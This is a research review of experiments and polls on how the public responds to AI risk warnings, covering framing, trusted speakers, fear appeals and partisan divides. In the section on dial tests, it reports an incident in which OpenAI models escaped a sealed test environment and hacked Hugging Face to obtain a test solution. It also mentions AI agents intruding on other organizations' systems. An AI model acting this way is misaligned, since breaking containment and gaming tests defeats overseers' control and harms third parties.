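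The researchers also randomly assigned people to see one of three sets of pictures or none. One set showed Amazon's Echo Dot and the logo of Apple's Siri, and another showed two personal robots. The third showed film villains: a Terminator, the logo of Skynet (the AI that builds it) and Ultron from the *Avengers* series. Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. Their answers gave a score from 0 to 4 for support for AI.

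Support averaged 2.59 after the positive sentence, 2.41 after the negative one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 in the control group. Only the difference between the positive and negative sentences was significant. Support was 0.09 points lower after the negative sentence than in the control group, about 2% of the scale, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

Pictures had no clear effect alone, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the positive sentence and saw the Echo Dot and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the warning and saw the film villains. That gap of 0.48 points, or 12% of the scale, exaggerates the effect because it compares the most extreme of 16 groups of about 120 people each, which would typically differ by about 0.3 points by chance alone. But text and picture matched best in these two groups, so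 Bingaman and colleagues are probably right that matching pictures strengthen a message.

The result also gives no sign that pictures of film villains made people dismiss the warning as silly. But people can oppose AI without believing that it could end humanity, and the survey didn't measure that belief.

Longer texts had larger effects in a 2025 experiment in the journal *Science Communication*. Hou and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that warnings can change views of AI. In a May 2024 survey, the researchers randomly assigned 3,165 Americans to read either only a definition of AI, as a control group, or one of two imitation news articles of just over 400 words. Both articles covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs and education, but one described AI's benefits and the other its risks. The table shows how much each article's readers differed from the control group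 on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | not significant | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | not significant | +0.31 |

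The second and third rows are identical in the published text, which may be a copying error. The risks article changed beliefs about AI's effects by 13% of the scale, far more than Bingaman and colleagues' single sentence changed support for AI. An obvious reason is that the article was longer. Another is that it closely matched the first question, as some of the texts did in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article, so the groups may also have differed in patience.

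The risks article was mostly about everyday problems, such as errors, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write, so its success doesn't show that people would believe a longer argument that AI could cause human extinction. Because the article combined so many risks, the experiment can't show which ones readers found most convincing. The article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation, but by only 3.5% of the scale, about a quarter of its effect on their beliefs. Brodeur and colleagues found an even larger gap of this kind with their text on electricity use.

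## Whose warnings are believed, and do real incidents persuade better?

Most of the experiments on arguments and images did not identify a speaker, but in public debate listeners judge the speaker along with the argument. Campaigners can also cite AI incidents that have already happened. In the summer of 2026, focus groups of conservatives found an AI catastrophe more plausible after hearing about a real incident than after hearing that company heads had warned of one. No controlled experiment seems to have tested that finding, and few have varied the source of an AI warning.

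### Two rounds of dial tests

The research firm Engagious ran dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July 2026, and ran a second round on 13 and 20 August. In both rounds, participants heard a script that argued for AI safety rules.

The July script told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about them. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident.

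OpenAI had disclosed that incident on 21 July. While it was testing the hacking skills of some models, they escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to find the solution to the test (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect". Future dangers that people had treated as conjecture in July now seemed real to them. Most participants had not heard of the incident, although it had been in the news for more than three weeks, and many were horrified.

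The firm recommends a script in this order:

1. **Present harms:** lost jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and loss of privacy.
2. **The incident:** an OpenAI model that escaped, hacked others and deceived people.
3. **Future risks:** people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. **Specific rules:** government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of incidents, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centers.

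Engagious chose most of this sequence before the research began. It expected familiar problems to earn the speaker some credibility that would help when the script moved on to catastrophe. It doesn't report testing any other order, so the groups provide no evidence that the order matters.

In July, participants supported the six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign may not need to cite the incident to win support for such rules. Citing it could still make AI risk more prominent in people's minds, but Engagious reports no measure of that.

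Conservatives accepted regulation reluctantly and preferred specific rules to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men feared that the United States would restrict itself while China did not, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them badly.

### Several changes at once

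Engagious changed more than the executives between the two rounds, as the table shows.

| Part of the script | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to take catastrophe seriously | Warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face incident |
| Effect of AI on people | AI makes people dumber | AI is dehumanizing |
| Likeness to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |

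Even in the first row, Engagious made two changes, removing three executives and adding an incident. If conservatives just disliked hearing from the executives, deleting their names might have worked as well. The claim about dehumanization also scored much better than the one it replaced, so participants may have been more receptive when they reached the part about catastrophe.

The third change could be the most important one besides the incident itself. Engagious thinks mentioning Hollywood gave people a familiar reference point, and participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*. Admitting that a danger sounds like a film may also deprive skeptics of an easy objection.

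The groups were small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to rounds, so the August participants may have been easier to persuade from the start. The published summary gives no dial scores or group sizes, so readers cannot judge what "sizable" means.

Engagious doesn't say who paid for the work. Its *Swing Voter Project* page describes the firm as a business that tests and refines messages for companies and issue campaigns. Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, which it calls the opposition, so the client probably wanted safety rules. Participants didn't believe the script's promises of miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy, or its claim that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious concluded that the script was full of weak arguments, but people who favor rapid AI development might have written a better one.

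They might also have disputed what the incident means. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it proved that AI safety needs openness and "broad access to AI for every defender". OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Critics of regulation could add that the models were running with reduced safeguards, and a speaker whose script leaves this out would be poorly prepared to answer. Engagious does not mention any of these replies among the arguments it tested.

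The incident could still plausibly persuade people because it is direct evidence that an AI system might do harmful things its developers never intended. Listeners have to accept this before they can believe that AI could overpower humanity. The incident is much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone, and it hardly bears on whether some people will use AI to control others.

A survey experiment could separate the effect of the incident from the effect of the executives' names. In a sample of 4,000 people, everyone would read a warning about catastrophic risk. A random half would see the executives' names in it, and a separate random draw would decide which half read about the incident. Each effect would be estimated by comparing 2,000 people with the other 2,000, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The study could still miss a modest difference between the parties.

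National polls don't show whether real incidents changed anyone's mind. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes further cases in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organizations' systems. In five national polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently, so the differences between their results can't be attributed to the incidents.

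### Trust in scientists and company leaders

Campaigners who don't want to rely on executives could turn to scientists, whom Americans trust more. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), people trusted independent scientists most and did not trust chief executives. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that wants much stricter control of advanced AI, asked Americans whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody, but university researchers were among the most trusted sources, along with international bodies, non-profit researchers and independent technology journalists.

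Democrats now trust scientists more than Republicans do. According to IFLScience's account of a January 2026 Pew Research Center report, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had confidence in scientists. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) notes that fifty years ago, Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did.

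These figures are about scientists in general, and people judge AI scientists differently. A study based on a national panel from 2023 to 2025 found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, but that these views depended less on politics (*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*). The main reason for the low ratings was a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. Someone who believes that may think poorly of AI scientists and still take their warnings seriously.

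The University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report that the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but give no figures for the gap. The parties hardly differed on how risky AI was for society. Among Republicans, Democrats and independents alike, 84% to 87% called it at least somewhat risky.

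People with more regard for science weren't more worried about AI either. Among those with the highest regard for science as an institution, 48% put AI in the top two of five risk categories, compared with 53% of those with the lowest. This is weak evidence about the influence of scientists' warnings, because the measure of regard includes confidence that science and technology benefit society, and that confidence would itself make AI seem less risky.

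Reputation polls suggest that conservatives think better of AI companies than liberals do, so a lower opinion of the companies probably doesn't explain why conservatives in the July groups rejected the executives' warnings. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of well-known companies, was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap for Anthropic was only 1 point, according to The Washington Times (2026).

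People can like a company without trusting its judgment about danger. Republicans may admire OpenAI because they expect it to help America win the AI race, and so have little patience with its chief executive's fears. Conservatives in the focus groups may also have heard the warnings as an argument for more government. During a public dispute between the government and Anthropic, the polling firm Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to judge the safety of AI models. Among Republicans, 38% chose the government and 9% chose Anthropic. Anthropic also trailed among all adults, by 30% to 14%.

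In September 2026, after the focus groups had met, Amodei called for slower AI development, and President Trump rejected a slowdown and blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject, Hendrix reports. Amodei's warnings may now be less convincing to conservatives who know that Trump disagrees with him than they were to the July groups.

### Experiments that vary the source

Researchers can test whether a trusted speaker changes more minds by giving people the same message from different speakers, which polls of trust don't do. Brodeur and colleagues ran this test with their texts about AI and electricity. The negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28.4 points on the 200-point scale when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 points when it came from a news article. The source made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes they measured, how much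 people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, chance could easily produce one such result.

But the two sources were similar. One text had a scientist reporting findings and the other had a journalist reporting scientists' findings, so both relied on scientific authority. The experiment suggests that a scientist's warning loses little persuasive force when a newspaper passes it on. It doesn't show how persuasive the same words would be from a company head, a politician or a priest. It also concerned electricity use, which frightens people less than extinction does.

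Another randomized study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, changed the speaker and the argument together. It gave 111 AI experts one of four passages. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. The passages also differed in style, so a difference between the groups could come from the writer's reputation or from what he wrote.

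The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws, showed voters quotes from public figures without naming the speakers (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with a statement by Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, that AI works against "the working man". Thirty-eight percent agreed with an optimistic quote from Altman.

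These figures measure agreement with the quotes without the speakers' names. Measuring the effect of the names would require a second, randomly assigned group that saw the same quotes with the names attached. If agreement with the pope's sentence rose to 70% in that group, for example, his name would have added 10 points. Without that comparison, the pope's lead over Hawley and Altman can't be credited to his authority, since his sentence was also much harder to disagree with.

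Campaigners might also cite agreement among experts instead of relying on any one speaker. No published experiment appears to have told a random group of people what share of AI experts expect a catastrophe and compared them with a control group. The closest test is the expert-opinion argument in the AI Impacts poll. It came last of eleven, but the argument was only that many well-placed people take the risk seriously.

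Such a message would be hard to write honestly, because AI experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. A campaign could truthfully say that many leading researchers think extinction is possible, but listeners who then learn that many others don't expect it may feel reassured or misled.

### Admission or advertising

People can interpret an AI company's warning about its own product in two opposite ways. The first is as an admission against interest. A chief executive who says AI could kill everyone risks losing customers and inviting strict laws, so listeners may think he would say it only if he believed it. One respondent to Toscano and Stone's survey seems to have reasoned this way, writing that "AI was a mistake, and the creators of it have said so themselves".

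A company's warning can also be read as advertising. A product that might overpower humanity must be very capable, which appeals to investors and to customers who want the strongest tool. The company may also hope for rules that it can afford and smaller rivals can't, as Lazar and colleagues suspected when company heads signed the 2023 extinction statement. Many Americans share that suspicion about rules. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% said industry-drafted regulations are mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% said they are mainly meant to protect the public. The question was about proposed regulations, though, and people may be less cynical about warnings.

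The same doubt can apply to a real incident when the company responsible describes it. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach "unprecedented" and said it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", so it was boasting as well as admitting fault. By late August, the company was calling the breach a "warning shot" to the world, according to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*.

But Hugging Face, the victim, had reported the breach a week before OpenAI's disclosure, so people did not have to take OpenAI's word that it happened. At the time, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it. No victim can confirm an executive's forecast, which may partly explain why the incident impressed conservatives who were unmoved by the executives, but Engagious did not test that explanation.

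No one appears to have tested whether people take company warnings as admissions or as advertising. In the July groups, liberals may have heard an admission while conservatives heard advertising, or conservatives may have objected to something else. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to three groups. Two would read the same warning from a company head, with an added sentence about either what a slowdown would cost the company or how the warning might help it attract investors. The third would read the warning from a university researcher with no money at stake. If people normally suspect advertising, the sentence about costs should make the executive more believable, while the sentence about investors should change little because people would already have thought of it.

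## Does fear lead to action, dismissal or fatalism?

Even people who trust the speaker and believe the warning may do nothing about it. Campaigners hope that fear will lead people to demand safety rules, but frightened people may also push the subject out of their minds or decide that catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does. The experiments mostly support the campaigners' hope, at least for attitudes and intentions, but few of them concern AI and few measured what people later did.

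The table shows the different pattern that each of these reactions leaves in survey answers. It includes reactance, in which people who feel that a message is meant to control them resist it and may shift toward the opposite view.

| Reaction | Belief in the risk | Belief that something can be done | Support for a safety law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Rises | Holds steady or rises | Rises |
| Dismissal | Holds steady or falls | No clear change | Holds steady or falls |
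| Fatalism | Rises | Falls | Holds steady or falls |
| Reactance | Holds steady or falls | No clear change | Falls |

### Two theories

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into doing something. The best-known theory of how these messages work is Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, which *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* describes in two steps. People first judge whether the threat is severe and could happen to them. If it seems serious enough, they judge whether they can do what the message recommends and whether doing it would help. Those who answer yes act to reduce the danger. The others reduce their fear instead, for example by telling themselves that they can text and drive safely.

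In the second step, people judge whether the remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). For smoking, the remedy is for the smoker to quit. AI is more complicated, because someone who hears "AI could kill everyone, so call your senator" can easily make the call but must also believe that calls influence senators and that a law would make AI safe. The model predicts that a warning without a believable remedy will lead to denial.

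According to terror management theory, people need protection from the knowledge that they will die, and they find it in self-esteem and in their worldview, such as their religion or patriotism. The theory predicts that a reminder of death first makes people avoid or dispute the subject, and later makes them defend their worldview more strongly.

Trippenbach and colleagues use this theory to explain why extinction warnings have not mobilized the public. They call it well established and predict that most people will actively dismiss a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". They suggest that "much of the population may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it". But they did not measure defensiveness, and extinction could have come last in their ranking for many reasons.

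They also give two other reasons why people dismiss the warning. People underestimate exponential growth, so rapid progress in AI seems unrealistic to them, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. If people dismiss the warning because it seems implausible or remote, a better explanation might persuade them, but if they dismiss it because it frightens them, a more vivid explanation could make matters worse.

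### What fear appeals usually do

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis that combined results from 248 samples, with 27,372 people in total. It compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behavior 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. A typical person who saw it ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

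The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the theory, which predicts that a fear appeal without an efficacy statement backfires, from a weak version, which predicts that it works less well. Their results support the weak version. They found no type of message, recommended behavior or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average.

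*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) used 158 comparisons with 19,736 people to test which kind of efficacy information affects intentions and behavior. Messages that said the remedy works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't mention whether it works. Telling people they could carry out the remedy made no difference (0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without).

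For an AI campaign, this suggests explaining why a safety law would work before assuring people that calling a legislator is easy. The evidence is indirect, however, because Bigsby and Albarracín mostly compared messages from different studies, which could differ in other ways. Only one study in their collection varied the two kinds of efficacy separately.

Three other results from Tannenbaum and colleagues bear on how to write a warning:

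- **How frightening to make it:** very frightening messages did no better or worse than moderately frightening ones. But only 21 samples allowed this comparison, and the confidence interval, from −0.34 to +0.24, leaves room for a sizable difference either way.
- **What to ask for:** messages worked better when they recommended doing something once (0.43) than when they recommended a repeated behavior (0.21). A petition or a single call to Congress fits this better than months of volunteering.
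- **Whom the danger threatens:** messages that stressed both how bad the harm was and the reader's own risk had an effect of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for those that stressed only how bad it was. The intervals overlap, so this difference is less certain.

Applying these averages to AI is risky. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection were about health, where the recommended behavior usually protects the person who adopts it. For messages about the environment or society, the closest category to AI, Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06, while Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for a similar category. One possible reason for the gap is that Tannenbaum and colleagues included attitudes and Bigsby and Albarracín did not, but both averages come from few studies.

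There is also less evidence on behavior than the number of studies suggests. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the reviewed studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

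### Do reminders of death make people defensive?

Attempts to repeat the experiments behind terror management theory have mostly failed since 2010, when the evidence still looked strong. That year, Burke and colleagues averaged the published experiments and found that reminders of death had an effect of 0.82 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) is the largest of these attempts to reproduce the defensive reaction. In the original 1994 experiment, Americans who had thought about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. Twenty-one American labs repeated the experiment with more than 2,200 people. About half of the labs followed a procedure developed with advice from the original researchers, and the rest designed their own from the published article. Neither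 group found the effect. The overall estimate was 0.07, with an interval from −0.03 to +0.17.

Klein and colleagues leave open the possibility that the effect is real. The labs collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election, and one of the original researchers said they would not have run the study at that time. The unusual political climate could have changed how people reacted to essays about America. But when Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed the data in many ways in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, most analyses gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed replications, one with 101 Norwegians and one with 784 Americans.

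One part of the theory has stronger support. In *Registered Replication Report*, 22 labs in 11 countries tested 3,447 people and confirmed that researchers can prompt thoughts of death. An extinction warning may well prompt them too, but that doesn't mean it would make the audience defensive.

These replications don't directly test the claim about AI, because they measured whether people defended their country or values after thinking about death, while Trippenbach and colleagues predict that people will dismiss the message that reminded them of death. The meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues is a closer test, because 89 of its 248 samples received messages that mentioned death. When researchers measured the result on the same day, these messages had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that did not mention it. After more than two weeks, the effect of messages that mentioned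 death was 0.35.

That pattern looks a little like the one terror management theory predicts, in which people resist at first and the message has a stronger effect later. Tannenbaum and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the data did not support the theory, because the confidence intervals overlapped. Requiring that the intervals not overlap is a strict test. A direct calculation from their published figures gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the same-day difference, although they report that a regression analysis did not support the theory either. The messages also covered different subjects, so the mention of death may not explain the difference. Mentioning death may weaken a message somewhat at first, but even on the same day these messages moved people in the intended direction on average, which is evidence against the idea that most people dismiss them.

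Experiments on AI also show little sign of widespread dismissal. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction raised readers' average belief that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe. If most readers had defensively rejected the idea, that average should have stayed the same or fallen.

### Frightening and hopeful articles about AI

Johanna Roniger tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI in her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles she had written. All three said that AI was advancing rapidly and could lead to catastrophe if bad actors misused it or it got out of control. The fear article described only the risks, the hope article emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. A grant from Lightspeed Grants helped pay for the participants.

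In Witte's terms, the hope article therefore combined a threat with some efficacy, while the fear article presented the threat almost alone. The strong version of the theory predicts that readers of the fear article would deny the threat. The table shows how readers responded.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed article, then the hope article |
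| Support for a federal agency that regulates AI as the FDA regulates drugs | Higher than in the control group after all three, with no significant differences between the articles |
| Support for a six-month pause on some AI development | The fear article had the strongest effect |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risk in the next six months | Higher than in the control group after the fear and hope articles, but the effects were small |

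In the control group, 2% of people called the risk of an existential catastrophe "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. Readers of the fear article were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk "extremely low". If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 300 people, and the confidence interval for the 7-point difference runs from about 3 to 11 points. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but more than nine in ten readers of the fear article still chose an answer below "extremely high".

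Roniger also asked people what they had felt while reading, how credible they found the article and how effective they thought regulation would be. She used the answers in a mediation analysis, which tries to identify the steps between a message and its effect. The fear article made people more afraid, and more fearful people saw more risk. But people also found the fear article less credible, which partly offset its effect.

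Readers who felt more fear again tended to support regulation more, but belief that regulation would work seemed to matter even more. Support was highest after the hope article, though not significantly higher than after the other articles. Roniger attributes this at least partly to credibility and to readers' greater confidence that regulation would work. Her result fits Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that fear appeals are more effective when they include a statement that the remedy works.

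Support for a pause followed a different pattern, in which fear increased support and hope reduced it. This may be because a pause is an emergency measure, and people who have just read about promising safety work see less need for one. If so, an encouraging message could help a campaign for ordinary regulation and hurt a campaign for a pause, even though both campaigns address the same danger.

The mediation results are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because the experiment randomized which article people read but not how afraid they felt or how confident they were in regulation. Someone who already feared AI might report more fear and also support a pause, even if the article changed neither. To show that confidence in regulation raises support, a researcher would have to change that confidence alone, for example by adding a paragraph about how drug approval has prevented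 harm.

Each emotion was represented by only one article, so readers might also have responded to a particular example or sentence rather than to the emotion. Roniger acknowledges this, and says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had difficulty choosing statistical methods. With groups of 300, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the articles, so it doesn't show that fear and hope are equally effective at raising support for regulation. The clearest result is that all three warnings raised that support, including the one that offered readers little hope.

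### When action takes effort

Roniger measured support and intentions, which take little effort to report. A much larger experiment on climate change included a task that took more effort. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to a control group or to one of 11 interventions, including a gloomy message designed to cause negative emotions. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information on social media. At the end, participants could search pages of numbers for certain combinations. For each page they completed, up to eight, the researchers paid to have a tree planted.

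The gloomy message raised willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But people who saw it seemed to plant fewer trees than the control group. None of the interventions increased tree planting, and none clearly reduced belief in climate change or support for climate policies.

Three other interventions also seemed to reduce tree planting, including an invitation to work together and writing a letter to a member of a future generation, neither of which sounds gloomy. This makes it hard to conclude that gloom makes people talk but discourages them from acting. The interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, and the tree task came last, so participants may have run out of time or patience. Some of the negative effects remained when Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time spent on each intervention, so time may not be the whole explanation.

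Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that a frightening exercise raised people's intentions to act on climate change, both individually and with others. They randomly assigned 7,624 Americans to a control group or one of 17 interventions. The intervention that raised intentions most asked people to imagine themselves suffering in a bad future that climate action could have prevented. It also made them more afraid and angrier. Imagining a good future that resulted from climate action did not significantly raise intentions.

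The results on efficacy did not fit fear-appeal theory neatly. Information about how much certain actions reduce emissions made people think those actions had more impact, but did not make them plan to do more. The frightening exercise raised intentions without raising perceived impact. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that changing beliefs about impact may be neither necessary nor sufficient to motivate action. However, the exercise described the bad future as preventable, so it was not a message of pure doom. The study also measured only what people said they would do, and the tree-planting results are a reason not to assume they would do it.

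Climate change is an imperfect guide to AI. People have heard for years that they can drive less or eat less meat, but few know what they could do about AI. Participants in the 63-country study also already believed in climate change, averaging about 86 out of 100 before the interventions. The interventions worked mostly on people who weren't skeptics, so an audience that doubts the danger of AI may respond less. The most useful lesson for AI campaigners is that a message can increase sharing without increasing effortful action.

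### Fatalism and reactance

None of the AI experiments described so far directly asked people whether a warning had left them feeling that catastrophe was inevitable. The experiments therefore don't establish whether extinction warnings cause fatalism.

The nearest sign of fatalism is the drop in confidence in safety testing among readers of Hou and colleagues' "Doomsday" packet. But these readers may not have given up on every remedy, since someone who decides that testing can't make AI safe may want a ban instead. Roniger's results suggest that fatalism wasn't widespread, because the fear article raised both perceived risk and support for regulation. Readers who thought nothing could help would have had little reason to support a new agency.

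A warning can raise average support for action while making a minority of readers fatalistic. Suppose that after reading a warning, 20 people in every 100 start to support a safety law and 10 stop supporting it because they think it is too late. Support rises by 10 points overall. Researchers could look for fatalism by asking the same people before and after the warning whether they think anyone can still prevent a catastrophe, and comparing the changes with those in a control group.

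Polls also can't show whether fear leads to action, dismissal or fatalism. In Jain's 2026 survey, most voters who thought extinction was likely did not name AI as a top issue. Some may have been fatalistic, but others may have expected extinction to be far off or been more worried about paying their bills.

Studies of other fear appeals give some reason to doubt that discouraging information usually makes people give up. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons in which a frightening message also said that the recommended behavior might not work, for example that people can catch HIV even when they use a condom. These messages still moved people toward the behavior, by 0.23 standard deviations. Messages that said the behavior was difficult had an effect of only 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero in ten comparisons with 575 people. These findings may not apply to a message that humanity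 has already lost control of AI, because that message leaves nothing to recommend, while a condom that sometimes fails still offers some protection.

Reactance might show up as anger at the message, a feeling of manipulation or a move toward the opposite view. The lower credibility of Roniger's fear article could reflect mild reactance, but readers may also have calmly decided that the article exaggerated. Some of the people who lowered their estimates in the AI Impacts poll may have resisted persuasion, while others may have found the argument weak. To tell reactance from disagreement, researchers would have to ask people whether they felt pressured, as well as whether they agreed.

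## Do AI risk messages divide people by party?

A warning about AI could raise average concern and still divide the public if the people who resist it belong mostly to one party. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on AI regulation already ranges from zero to more than 20 points, depending on the question. Few experiments have tested whether messages widen that gap, and the largest found no significant difference in their effects on the left and the right.

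### The gap that already exists

In February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July, the shares were 80% and 58%. The gap between the parties went from 24 points to 22, a change that could easily be due to chance. These figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each, most of whom took part in both.

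In the summer survey, only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said the government had done too much to regulate AI. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call the amount of regulation about right (31% to 12%).

By contrast, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports "negligible" partisan differences. In its online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch.

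Two polls from the autumn show how far the gap between Democrats and Republicans can vary. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether people wanted more regulation of AI. *Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September with no named sponsor, asked whether they approved of the president's AI policy. In the table, a plus sign means more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

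| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June–July | 80% | 58% | +22 |
| Wants more regulation of AI | Navigator, October | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| Government, not companies, should lead on safety standards | AI Policy Institute, June | 67% | 61% | +6 |
| The most powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute, June | 88% | 83% | +5 |
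| Supports mandatory safety testing before release | AI Policy Institute, June | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Supports national security testing | AI Policy Institute, June | 56% | 65% | −9 |
| Supports export controls on AI | AI Policy Institute, June | 61% | 72% | −11 |
| Approves of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September | 4% | 40% | −36 |

### How wording changes the gap

Annenberg asked people to judge the government, which had a Republican president in 2026. A Republican who trusts Donald Trump may answer "about the right amount" and still want an off switch, while a Democrat who distrusts him may answer "too little" about almost any subject. Navigator instead asked people what they wanted, which may be one reason its partisan gap was smaller. The polls also used different samples in different months, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

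The word "regulation" also raises an old argument between the parties about how much government should interfere with business. An off switch is a safety feature familiar from factory machines, and the statement didn't mention which agency would require it or what it would cost. The AI Policy Institute asked people to agree or disagree, a format that tends to encourage agreement, and when nearly everyone agrees, the parties can't differ much.

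Questions about the same aim can divide the parties differently. In the June poll, 77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans supported keeping AI from America's adversaries. But support for export controls, one way to do that, was 11 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Perhaps "export controls" sounded to Democrats like Trump's trade policy, though the poll didn't ask why.

The AI Policy Institute's party figures are also imprecise, because the sample included only about 340 Republicans. If it had a similar number of Democrats, the margin of error for the gap between the parties would be about 7 points on the off switch and 10 points on less popular measures. In another of its polls, reported in Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal review of advanced models before release. In June, 64% of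 Democrats and 66% of Republicans did. Neither result alone is strong evidence of how the parties differ.

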